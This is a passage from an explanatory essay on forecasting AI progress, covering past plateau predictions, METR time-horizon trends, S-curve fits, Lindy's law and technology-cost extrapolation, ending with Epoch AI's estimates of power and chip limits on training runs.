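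Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Critics note that AI is much better at proving things than at asking deep new questions. Patel replies that this weakness matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know which methods work, and persistence and combining known ideas can achieve a lot.

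Patel also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. That figure measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintains that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work.

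Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the 2023 estimate of the limits of CMOS chips, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. The other debater, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance of an explosion by 2029 above 50 per cent and expected superintelligence in 2027. Even Erdil's 20 per cent is high for an event of that size. Both agreed that society needs a plan for it.

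Better data could narrow these disagreements. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If those times keep falling while research compute grows slowly, Patel's forecast becomes more likely. If they level off at several months, progress could still be fast, but only if each new model is a large improvement.

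## Predictions that AI had reached a plateau

Some researchers, including Gary Marcus in a March 2022 essay, announced that AI had hit a limit. In November 2024 the press reported that new models were disappointing their makers, and many people took a talk by Ilya Sutskever that December to mean that progress had reached a limit. Each time, there was a real problem with one way of improving AI, but it did not follow that AI as a whole was levelling off, and that conclusion turned out to be wrong.

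### The wall of 2022

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), the cognitive scientist Marcus argued that AI was reaching a plateau. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is the method behind today's language models. Marcus was more cautious in the text than in the title, writing only that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that language models predict text better, in a regular way, as they get more data and computation. Marcus objected that predicting the next word is not the same as understanding, and that these "scaling laws" were only observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had. Models larger than GPT-3 were already showing weaker gains in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In a 2021 contest to play the dungeon game NetHack, a program built from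 explicit rules beat the best neural network by 3 to 1. Marcus wanted researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic programs like that one.

Larger training runs continued to improve models after the essay appeared. GPT-4 came out a year later, trained with roughly 70 times as much computation as GPT-3. It scored 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, compared with 70 per cent for GPT-3.5, which dates from the same month as the essay. METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 5 minutes for GPT-4.

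Marcus had a point about truthfulness, though. OpenAI reported that before the final stage of training, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at avoiding common falsehoods, so size alone did little for truthfulness. GPT-4 improved a great deal after OpenAI trained it further on human feedback. Developers have also adopted a version of the hybrid that Marcus wanted, since current models can write and run ordinary programs and send their proofs to a checker.

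Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. GPT-4 could not disprove that claim, which is different from the claim that returns were diminishing in 2022. Two years after the essay, Marcus stood by the original concerns in *deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*.

Marcus's 2022 essay describes an older case. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks have severe limits, and they doubted that more complex networks would do much better. Enthusiasm for neural networks then cooled for more than a decade. Marcus accepts the proof but calls the doubts about more complex networks "in hindsight unduly pessimistic".

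### Running out of text

By late 2024, predictions of a plateau centred on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. On 9 November The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might be no better at coding. A few days later Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had long championed larger models, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "there is no wall" on X in response.

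Sutskever explained at the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver on 13 December that computing power keeps growing but the supply of text does not, because "we have but one internet". He compared data to fossil fuel and said that pretraining as we know it would "unquestionably end". He still expected superintelligence eventually, and named possible successors to pretraining, including AI agents, training data written by AI, and more computation when a model answers.

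The shortage is real, and a rough calculation shows how near it is. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that a fixed amount of computation gives the best model when there are about 20 tokens of training text for each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the ideal amount of text is roughly

D = 1.8 · √C

where D is the number of tokens and C is the number of operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens. A run 100 times as large needs only ten times as much text.

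Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. By the formula, that is enough text for a training run of 2.7×10²⁸ operations, which fivefold annual growth from 10²⁶ would reach in three and a half years. Companies often train smaller models on more text than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run, and this brings the shortage closer. In 2022 the group had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, but it moved its forecast later after accepting that filtered web pages work well and that a model can usefully train on the same text several times.

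The press reports about Orion were broadly right. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. It was better than GPT-4o, the previous general model, but so expensive to run that within two months OpenAI announced it would withdraw the model from its service for software developers.

### How training for reasoning got round the shortage

A successor was already on sale when those reports appeared. OpenAI had released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, in September 2024.

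Developers train such a model by giving a pretrained model problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations or coding tasks with tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Over many rounds, the model learns to work at length, check its results and try something else when an approach fails. Because it learns from its own attempts, developers need more problems and computation but hardly any new human text.

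The Chinese company DeepSeek published a clear demonstration in January 2025. It applied only this kind of training to a pretrained model, without showing it any human-written solutions. The model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent without any change to its pretraining.

OpenAI's own figures show that bigger pretraining runs still raised scores on the same competition, but that training for reasoning raised them far more. GPT-4o scored 9 per cent, the much larger GPT-4.5 scored 37 per cent, and o3-mini, a small model trained to reason, scored 87 per cent at a tiny fraction of GPT-4.5's price.

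Time horizons also kept rising. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a time horizon of 9 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (Tdo, 2025) lists 92 minutes for o3, 110 for Grok 4 and 137 for GPT-5, all released between April and August 2025. The limit on text did block one method of improving models, but a replacement already worked and had paying customers.

Training models to reason works best where a program can check the answer, and some of the gain may come only once. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. By November 2026 the evidence on this was mixed. The doubling time of 3.6 months from Kinniment and colleagues amounts to tenfold growth a year, but the best time horizon METR had measured for a public model rose only about 5.5-fold in the twelve months to November, from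 293 minutes to at most 1,620. The two measurements also used different sets of tasks.

Pretraining also continued to produce gains. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited improvements in both pretraining and later training, and said the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen.

### An S-curve with its bend in June 2025

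Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued from the shape of the graph, whereas Marcus and Sutskever had argued from the weaknesses of a method. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. They argued that the data support a plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth.

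They also proposed a reason for one. In their second model, two technologies multiply:

time horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base is the ability that comes from pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning. Reasoning is the ability added by training to reason, and it is zero for models without that training. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of their contributions. The fit puts the inflection point of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, total ability kept rising because reasoning arrived just as gains from pretraining were slowing, but the total will flatten too once gains from reasoning slow, unless there is another breakthrough.

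A theorem in the paper concerns the product of several equally steep S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. At first the product grows exponentially, and faster than any single curve, because the curves' growth rates add up. As each curve levels off, it stops contributing to the total growth rate. With three curves, growth starts at three times a single curve's initial rate, falls to about twice that rate, then to about that rate, and finally to zero.

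The number of curves is fixed from the start, so the theorem cannot show when new technologies will stop arriving. It also conflicts with the historical data, because the proportional growth rate of a product of such curves can only fall, whereas the growth of time horizons sped up from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data allows growth to speed up, because the 1 in its formula lets reasoning start from nothing, but the theorem omits that term.

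### How good the fit was

The single S-curve misses the 15 time horizons by about 5 minutes on average (root mean square error), compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. This difference is not decisive, because Ge and colleagues tested both curves on the data used to fit them, and the S-curve has three adjustable parameters while the exponential has two. A more flexible curve usually has a lower error in such a test, whether or not it forecasts better.

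They also fitted the curves in different ways, which they admit makes the comparison unfair. They tried a version of the second model in which base and reasoning each grow exponentially. With a small enough reasoning part, this version can match METR's exponential arbitrarily closely, so it should fit at least as well. Its error is instead 54 minutes, three times that of METR's exponential, which shows how much the fitting method matters.

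The most serious problem is that the S-curve's errors are measured in minutes, so the result depends mostly on the newest models. GPT-2's time horizon is 2 seconds. A curve that put it at 2 minutes, sixty times too high, would add only about 0.3 to the average squared error. A 10 per cent error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon is 162 minutes, would add about 17.

A logistic curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, so the inflection point also determines the ceiling. On 6 June 2025 the best time horizon was between o3's 92 minutes and Grok 4's 110, so the ceiling is about 200 minutes. A logistic curve with that ceiling and inflection point that also passes through 162 minutes in November 2025 fits the recent models well. But it gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 10 seconds, when METR measured about 5 minutes, and GPT-2 a time horizon of about a fifty-thousandth of a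 second.

The data showed no slowdown on a logarithmic scale. The best time horizon rose from about an hour in February 2025 to 162 minutes in November. That is a doubling every six months, slightly faster than METR's long-run trend of seven months. The table extends both that trend and the S-curve.

| Model or date | Measured time horizon, minutes | S-curve with a ceiling of 200 | Doubling every seven months |
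|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 137 | 126 | 102 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 162 | 162 | 143 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 293 | 163 | 146 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 719 | 179 | 185 |
| Best public models, November 2026 | up to 1,620 | 198 | 470 |

METR had published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared. The estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, well above the ceiling, but the margin of error ran from under 2 hours to over 20, so this result alone could not rule out the ceiling. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 did so within weeks, since even the bottom of its range was 5.3 hours.

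METR changed its tasks, so the later figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. In January 2026 it adopted a larger set with more long tasks, and this alone cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 from 9 minutes to 4 (METR, 2026). The 27-hour figure that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November comes from new, harder tasks. Still, if the best models' time horizons had stopped growing at 200 minutes, the new tasks would have to overstate them eightfold.

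The exponential with a seven-month doubling time also did badly. Both it and the S-curve predicted a time horizon of about three hours for February 2026, when METR measured twelve. Neither curve predicted the acceleration, but by November the S-curve was too low by a factor of eight, compared with three for the exponential.

The second model has a higher ceiling. Ge and colleagues say its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, when a seven-month doubling gives a time horizon of roughly five hours. Reasoning is then about halfway up its curve. If base ability has nearly levelled off by then, the ceiling is at most about ten hours, which is also below the later measurements.

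Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, repeats this aim and also calls for stricter ways to test AI forecasts. The seven-month trend was indeed a poor guide to 2026. But both versions also make the much stronger claim that the data does not support exponential growth even over short periods. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the paper as its leading example of an S-curve drawn too early.

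### Why a ceiling stays hidden

A logistic curve falls below the exponential it started as by exactly the share of the ceiling it has reached.

Suppose that a quantity stands at 100 and its true ceiling is 1,000, which puts it 10 per cent below its original exponential. A forecaster who can measure this gap to within 10 percentage points would put it between 0 per cent, which implies no ceiling, and 20 per cent, which implies a ceiling of 500. After two more doubling times, the quantity is at about 310 and the gap is 31 per cent. The same measurement error now gives a ceiling between about 750 and 1,500. This estimate is useful, but by then the quantity is almost a third of the way to its ceiling. The example also understates the difficulty, since it assumes that the forecaster knows the original exponential perfectly.

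A 2026 reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found the same problem in the real data. It treats METR's tasks like exam questions and jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability. It then fits four curves to ability over time: a straight line, which means exponential growth in time horizons; a quadratic, which bends upwards; a power law, which can bend either way; and a curve that levels off at a ceiling. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ. The table gives the forecast dates at which AI would succeed at half of all tasks of a given length, with 95 per cent intervals. Some forecasters treat 125 years as the task length at which AI could take over programming.

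| Shape | Tasks of one month | Tasks of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

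The data supported an explosion no better than a plateau. The reanalysis also fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, and the estimated date hardly moved from the initial assumption.

A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would favour a straight line or a slight upward bend. The author added the older models, and the four shapes still scored about the same. Korenblit, a data science student who extended the analysis, tried a line with a single bend. The fitted line bent in early 2024 and fit slightly better than a straight line, a result Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

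The length of tasks that AI models can complete has so far grown close to exponentially. Its doubling time, estimated from models up to GPT-5.2, is 4.3 months. Extended from one hour in February 2025, that trend gives about 29 hours for November 2026, close to METR's figure of 27 hours. This is some evidence against a ceiling of a few hours, but little evidence for or against a ceiling of a few months.

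### What a time horizon measures

All these curves depend on how long people take to do METR's tasks, and METR often doesn't know. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29 per cent of the 228 tasks had no usable measured time, so METR relied on an expert's estimate. Long tasks are the worst affected. A statistician who works with METR commented under the reanalysis that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had a time from someone who had completed them. The statistician also recalled hearing that, where METR had both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of three.

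ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much such errors matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is mostly reassuring for arguments about a plateau, because they concern the growth rate. However, the growth rate could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make long tasks seem shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

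The choice of tasks matters most for the newest models. METR (2026) found that leaving out the 15 per cent of tasks that are public cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent, while most other models' estimates hardly changed. In May 2026 METR warned that its task set could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so it needed new tasks by November.

A time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, can also give a false impression of consistency. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

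Equal steps on METR's graph may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of this easy stretch in 2024, which may account for part of the acceleration that year but cannot account for the growth since then.

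Ramez Naam's criticism is about real work. OpenAI and Google have published estimates of the length of the tasks their models complete inside the companies. Naam compared these estimates with the time horizons inferred from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the inferred time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

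The inferred time horizons are not METR measurements, which weakens the comparison. Naam also responds to the objection that some of the companies' tasks were impossible. If more than a fifth were, even a perfect model would fall short of the 80 per cent threshold. But METR has found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Progress on real work could therefore be slower than on METR's tasks, even if neither has reached a plateau.

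### Forecasts that were too fast

Predictions of rapid progress have failed as well. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of deep learning, said that people should "stop training radiologists now" and that deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years. Marcus pointed out in the 2022 essay that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. Hinton made much the same mistake as the people who announced a plateau, because he drew a conclusion about a whole profession from deep learning's quick improvement at one task, reading images.

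*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred in its first months. It predicted that AI would score 85 per cent by the end of that August on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. A commenter on tdo's page noted that the best score was about 75 per cent. Another commenter read the scenario's graph as showing a time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, at a success rate of 80 per cent. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model it had measured by then, was 42 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about an hour in February 2026, a quarter of the scenario's figure for two months earlier.

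## How to estimate whether a trend will last

Forecasters have predicted the end of AI progress too early, and they have also expected progress to be faster than it was. The easiest way to estimate how long a trend will last is to start from its age alone. Forecasters can also check how well people have extrapolated similar trends or, hardest of all, model what drives this one.

### Starting from age alone

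Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The name comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen whose customers had a theory about how long comedians' careers would last. According to *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023), the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot turned this theory into a general law in 1982.

In May 2026 Scott Alexander proposed the law as the default forecast for AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He dates the era of scaling up AI from 2019, which made the trend seven years old. Someone who knows nothing else about it should then expect roughly seven more years, with a 22 per cent chance that it ends within two.

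The reasoning goes back to the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott had no reason to think he was visiting at a special moment, so his visit was equally likely to come at any point in the Wall's lifetime. There was a 50 per cent chance that it came in the middle half, in which case the Wall would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years, between a third of its age and three times its age. Gott told a friend this range, and the Wall came down 20 years later.

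The same assumption gives Alexander's figure. Suppose a trend is T years old and will last R more, so that the fraction already over is T/(T + R). On Gott's assumption, this fraction is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t more years exactly when the fraction is T/(T + t) or less, and the chance of that is

P(at least t more years) = T / (T + t)

For a seven-year trend and two more years, this is 7/9, or 78 per cent, which leaves 22 per cent for an earlier end.

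Alexander illustrates the idea with two geysers, one that last erupted 10 minutes ago and one that last erupted 100,000 years ago. By the formula, the chance of an eruption within the next hour is 86 per cent for the recently active geyser and about one in 900 million for the dormant one.

The formula gives a seven-year trend a 50 per cent chance of lasting at least seven more years, so seven is the median. Alexander writes that a process continues that long "on average", but the average under this formula is infinite because very long durations are likely enough to keep pushing it up. The trend has a 10 per cent chance of lasting at least 63 more years and a 1 per cent chance of lasting at least 693. If we count every duration above 100 years as 100, the average is 19 years. If we raise the cut-off to 1,000 years, the average is 35, and it keeps rising with higher cut-offs.

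Ord describes another version of Lindy's law, in which the *average* remaining life equals the age. The chance of surviving t more years is then the square of T/(T + t). Under this version, a seven-year trend has a 40 per cent chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining life is only 2.9 years. So anyone who quotes the law should say which version they mean.

### When Lindy's law is a good guess

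Gott tested the rule on 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows that were running on the day his 1993 paper appeared. He predicted with 95 per cent confidence that each would keep running for between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within the range. In *Space Longevity*, Gott reports a success rate of 94.55 per cent for the 313 world leaders in power on the same day, with one case undecided.

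These tests are less impressive than they look. For a seven-year trend, the 95 per cent range runs from about nine weeks to 273 years. Ord also shows that if people apply the median version throughout a thing's life, they will guess too high half the time and too low half the time, whatever the true lifespans are. This is true even for human lives, because the rule badly underestimates how long babies will live and badly overestimates how long old people will, and the errors balance.

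The physicist Carlton Caves made this point in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), using a list of 24 dogs that belonged to members of a university department in 1999. Six were over ten years old, and by Gott's rule each had an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would die before then. If the rule were right, Gott could expect to win $3,000 overall. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole list. By mid-2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

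Caves's explanation is that a forecaster who knows a thing's age should start from what they already believed about such lifespans and rule out the ones that are now too short. If S(x) is the chance, judged beforehand, that the thing lasts at least x years, then

P(at least t more years) = S(T + t) / S(T)

This equals Gott's formula only if S(x) is proportional to 1/x, which means that the thing has no typical lifespan. Dogs have one, so the formula does not apply to them. Caves also applied the rule to the Chicago Cubs, a baseball team that in 2008 had not won the World Series for a century and would next win it in 2016. Gott's rule gave them an even chance of going another 99 years without a title, but that chance was 3.5 per cent if all 30 teams were equally likely to win each year.

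Gott's rule happens to fit the lengths of Broadway runs fairly well. Olum (2002), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, found that Gott's assumptions do not fit the full record, but that among the longer runs, the number of shows falls with run length at close to the rate the rule requires. This pattern is specific to theatre, and it took data on run lengths to discover it.

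Ord gives a better reason to use the rule for a poorly understood trend. Suppose the trend has the same chance of breaking every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each year the trend survives is evidence that the chance is low, so our estimate of it should fall even though the chance itself stays the same. In the early nineteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out that if every value of that chance is equally likely at the start, the probability of a break in the next year after n unbroken years is 1/(n + 2). For a seven-year trend that is 11 per cent, and the probability of a break within two years is 20 per cent, close to Alexander's 22 per cent.

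A version of the law still holds if the yearly risk of a trend ending rises steadily, but not if it rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in old age. The risk may rise exponentially for some AI trends. Spending on training frontier models has grown about 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate each new year costs more than all the earlier years combined.

### Start dates, walls and share prices

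Yarrow Bouchard, who compared AI forecasts with a car accelerating past the speed of light, rejected Lindy's law in the same exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum. One objection is that someone who applies the rule to a show every night will still predict on closing night that it is only halfway through its run. That is true, but any forecast based only on age has a similar problem.

The start date matters more. Alexander admits that people choose 2019 "sort of arbitrarily", and the table shows the results that other start dates would have given in May 2026.

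| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Median time left | Chance of a change within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, the start of Epoch AI's trend in training compute across AI | 16 years | 16 years | 11 per cent |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 7 years | 22 per cent |
| September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 54 per cent |

Alexander's wording supports using the last row. In the geyser passage, he puts the expected time until a mysterious trend changes shape as equal to the time since its last change. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. That was a change of pace, so the time should be counted from September 2024. Because progress sped up then and could do so again, the 54 per cent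 is the chance of a new pace in either direction, and the chance of a stall is lower.

In Bouchard's other examples, we know more than the trend's age. One is the driver ten metres from a wall, and another is a person who ate one sandwich yesterday and two today. Gott's formula gives this two-day trend a one in sixteen chance of doubling daily for another thirty days, by which time the person would be eating over a billion sandwiches a day. Defenders of the law reply that it is only a starting point, and that forecasters should begin with a wide range of possibilities and narrow it as they learn about the particular case. This seems right, though it means the law adds little wherever good evidence exists.

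Bouchard also argued that if Lindy's law were true, investors could beat the market by buying the 100 shares that had risen most over three years and holding them for three more. Another commenter answered that buying recent winners is moderately profitable for a while before the gains reverse. Bouchard correctly replied that shares still don't repeat their previous three years' gains. But share prices are an odd test of the law, because investors bid up a company's price as soon as they expect it to grow, so the growth they expected doesn't raise the price again when it comes. Nobody can bring forward the future progress of AI models in this way.

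Alexander's remaining point is about the burden of proof. Under Lindy's law, a seven-year trend has a one-in-eight chance of ending within a year, so anyone who predicts that it will needs a reason. Alexander asks them either to present a model of the causes or to explain why they don't start from Lindy's law.

### How well extrapolation has worked before

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tests forecasting formulas on yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. It uses hindcasting, which means fitting a formula only to data from before some past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next.

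Two simple formulas did well. A generalised Moore's law assumes that cost falls by the same factor every year. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, assumes that cost falls by the same factor every time the total number ever produced doubles:

cost = B · x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, B is a constant and w is how quickly producers learn. Wright's law did slightly better. The two are hard to tell apart because production itself usually grew exponentially, so each doubling of production took about the same number of years. The difference could matter a great deal for AI. If progress depends only on time, a pause in building data centres would hardly affect it, but if progress depends on cumulative effort, the pause would slow it down.

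Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula that combined time and production. It fitted past data well but forecast badly, so they dropped it. A formula with more adjustable parameters can fit noise in the data, which is also a risk when fitting S-curves to a handful of AI models.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, went on to ask how wrong a forecaster should expect to be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The typical error of a forecast is then roughly

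K · √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is how many years ahead the forecast goes, and m is how many years of data it uses. The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term arises because the forecaster has estimated the slope from limited data, and an error in the slope causes a larger forecast error further ahead.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 years of data | Typical error with 16 years of data |
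|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 K | 1.0 K |
| 5 | 3.2 K | 2.6 K |
| 10 | 5.5 K | 4.0 K |
| 20 | 10 K | 6.7 K |

Farmer and Lafond used earlier data to make 6,391 forecasts of past technological progress, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but they were about 1.4 times as large, because years of unusually fast or slow progress tend to cluster. Progress was also slightly slower than forecast over long periods. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make extrapolation useless.

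Farmer and Lafond use solar panels as their worked example. The price per watt of capacity fell by about 10 per cent a year from 1980 to $0.82 in 2013, and a typical yearly shock was 15 per cent. Extending the trend gives about $0.15 in 2030. With the correction for clustered shocks, the typical error is a factor of 2.8 in either direction, and they put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 per cent. This forecast is much more useful than a trend line alone because a planner can see how much to rely on it.

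The results apply only loosely to AI. They concern costs, while most arguments about AI concern ability. AI has also changed faster than any technology in the set. DNA sequencing, the fastest, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year, whereas training compute has grown fivefold a year. Faster technologies also had larger shocks. The size of the shocks, K, was roughly three-quarters of the yearly improvement on the logarithmic scale.

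The sample probably also makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond used whatever data they could find, and people are more likely to keep long records of technologies that succeed. They also left out 13 technologies because the full record showed no clear improvement, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Experts did no better than extrapolation in that case, and for decades their forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

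### Levelling-off that forecasters expected too soon

Solar power is also the best-known case of experts expecting a trend to flatten when it did not. A chart by A. E. Hoekstra, which *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces under the wrong organisation's name, compares projections from successive editions of the International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *World Energy Outlook* with what happened. In edition after edition, projected yearly installations level off or even dip, while actual installations keep climbing. The IEA presents many of its projections as scenarios under existing policies, which excuses some of the gap, but missing in the same direction so many times is harder to excuse.

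Wright's law suggests that the projection of flat solar installations went wrong because it left out most of a feedback loop. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, and the increased production makes panels cheaper still.

Alexander's other example is the United Nations' projections of birth rates. In countries where birth rates were falling, the UN repeatedly projected that the decline would slow, but it continued at the same pace. A birth rate cannot go below zero, so the UN was right that the decline must slow eventually. Alexander thinks it may have done so in South Korea in 2025, but birth rates in Colombia and Chile were still dropping.

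These cases show that experts can see a real limit and still expect it much too soon, but not how often that happens. Alexander chose them for a "Hall Of Fame" of mistakes, and someone with the opposite view could fill another with trends that did stall, such as clock speeds, the airspeed record and Spain's economic growth before 2009. Three failed forecasts of a levelling-off look the same whether they came from a total of four, which would make such forecasts nearly worthless, or three hundred, which would make them excellent. To find a base rate, someone has to define the group of trends first, fix a period, and count every trend in the group, including the dull ones. Despite the gaps in their sample, Farmer and Lafond came closer to this than anyone who argues from anecdotes.

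### Working out what runs out first

A forecaster who knows what a trend depends on can list the inputs and work out when each will run short. If an input now stands at x, grows by a factor g each year and cannot exceed K, it reaches its ceiling after

log(K/x) / log(g)

years. The input with the shortest time is the first candidate for the binding limit. The forecaster then has to ask whether anything could replace it.

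Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) applied this approach to training compute, which was then growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI asked how large a single training run could be in 2030 under each of four limits.

| Limit | Largest training run in 2030, operations |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
| Electricity across linked sites | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
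| Supply of AI chips | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Delays between steps that must run in sequence | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of about 2×10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible, which would be as big a step up from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. Electricity would probably run short first, followed by chips. The estimated ranges for these limits are very wide, but if training compute grows fourfold a year, a hundredfold difference in the ceiling changes the date of reaching it by only 3.3 years.

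The electricity estimate shows how such a calculation works. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024 with 4×10²⁵ operations, on 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2×10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, the switch to 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 6 gigawatts.

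On the supply side, Epoch AI expected American data centres to have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030, up from 3 at the end of 2023. It assumed that the largest company would have a third of this and could devote 80 per cent of its share to one training run. That would give the run about 8 gigawatts, slightly more than it would need.

### How the 2024 forecast looks in 2026

Chips have improved faster than Epoch AI assumed. It expected them to do eight times as many operations per joule by 2030 as the chips used to train Llama. NVIDIA's figures for its Rubin chip imply an increase of about 12 times, counting the energy used by the rest of the data centre. This compares 8-bit operations on Rubin with 16-bit operations on Llama's chips. With Rubin's figures, the training run would need about 3.8 gigawatts instead of 6.

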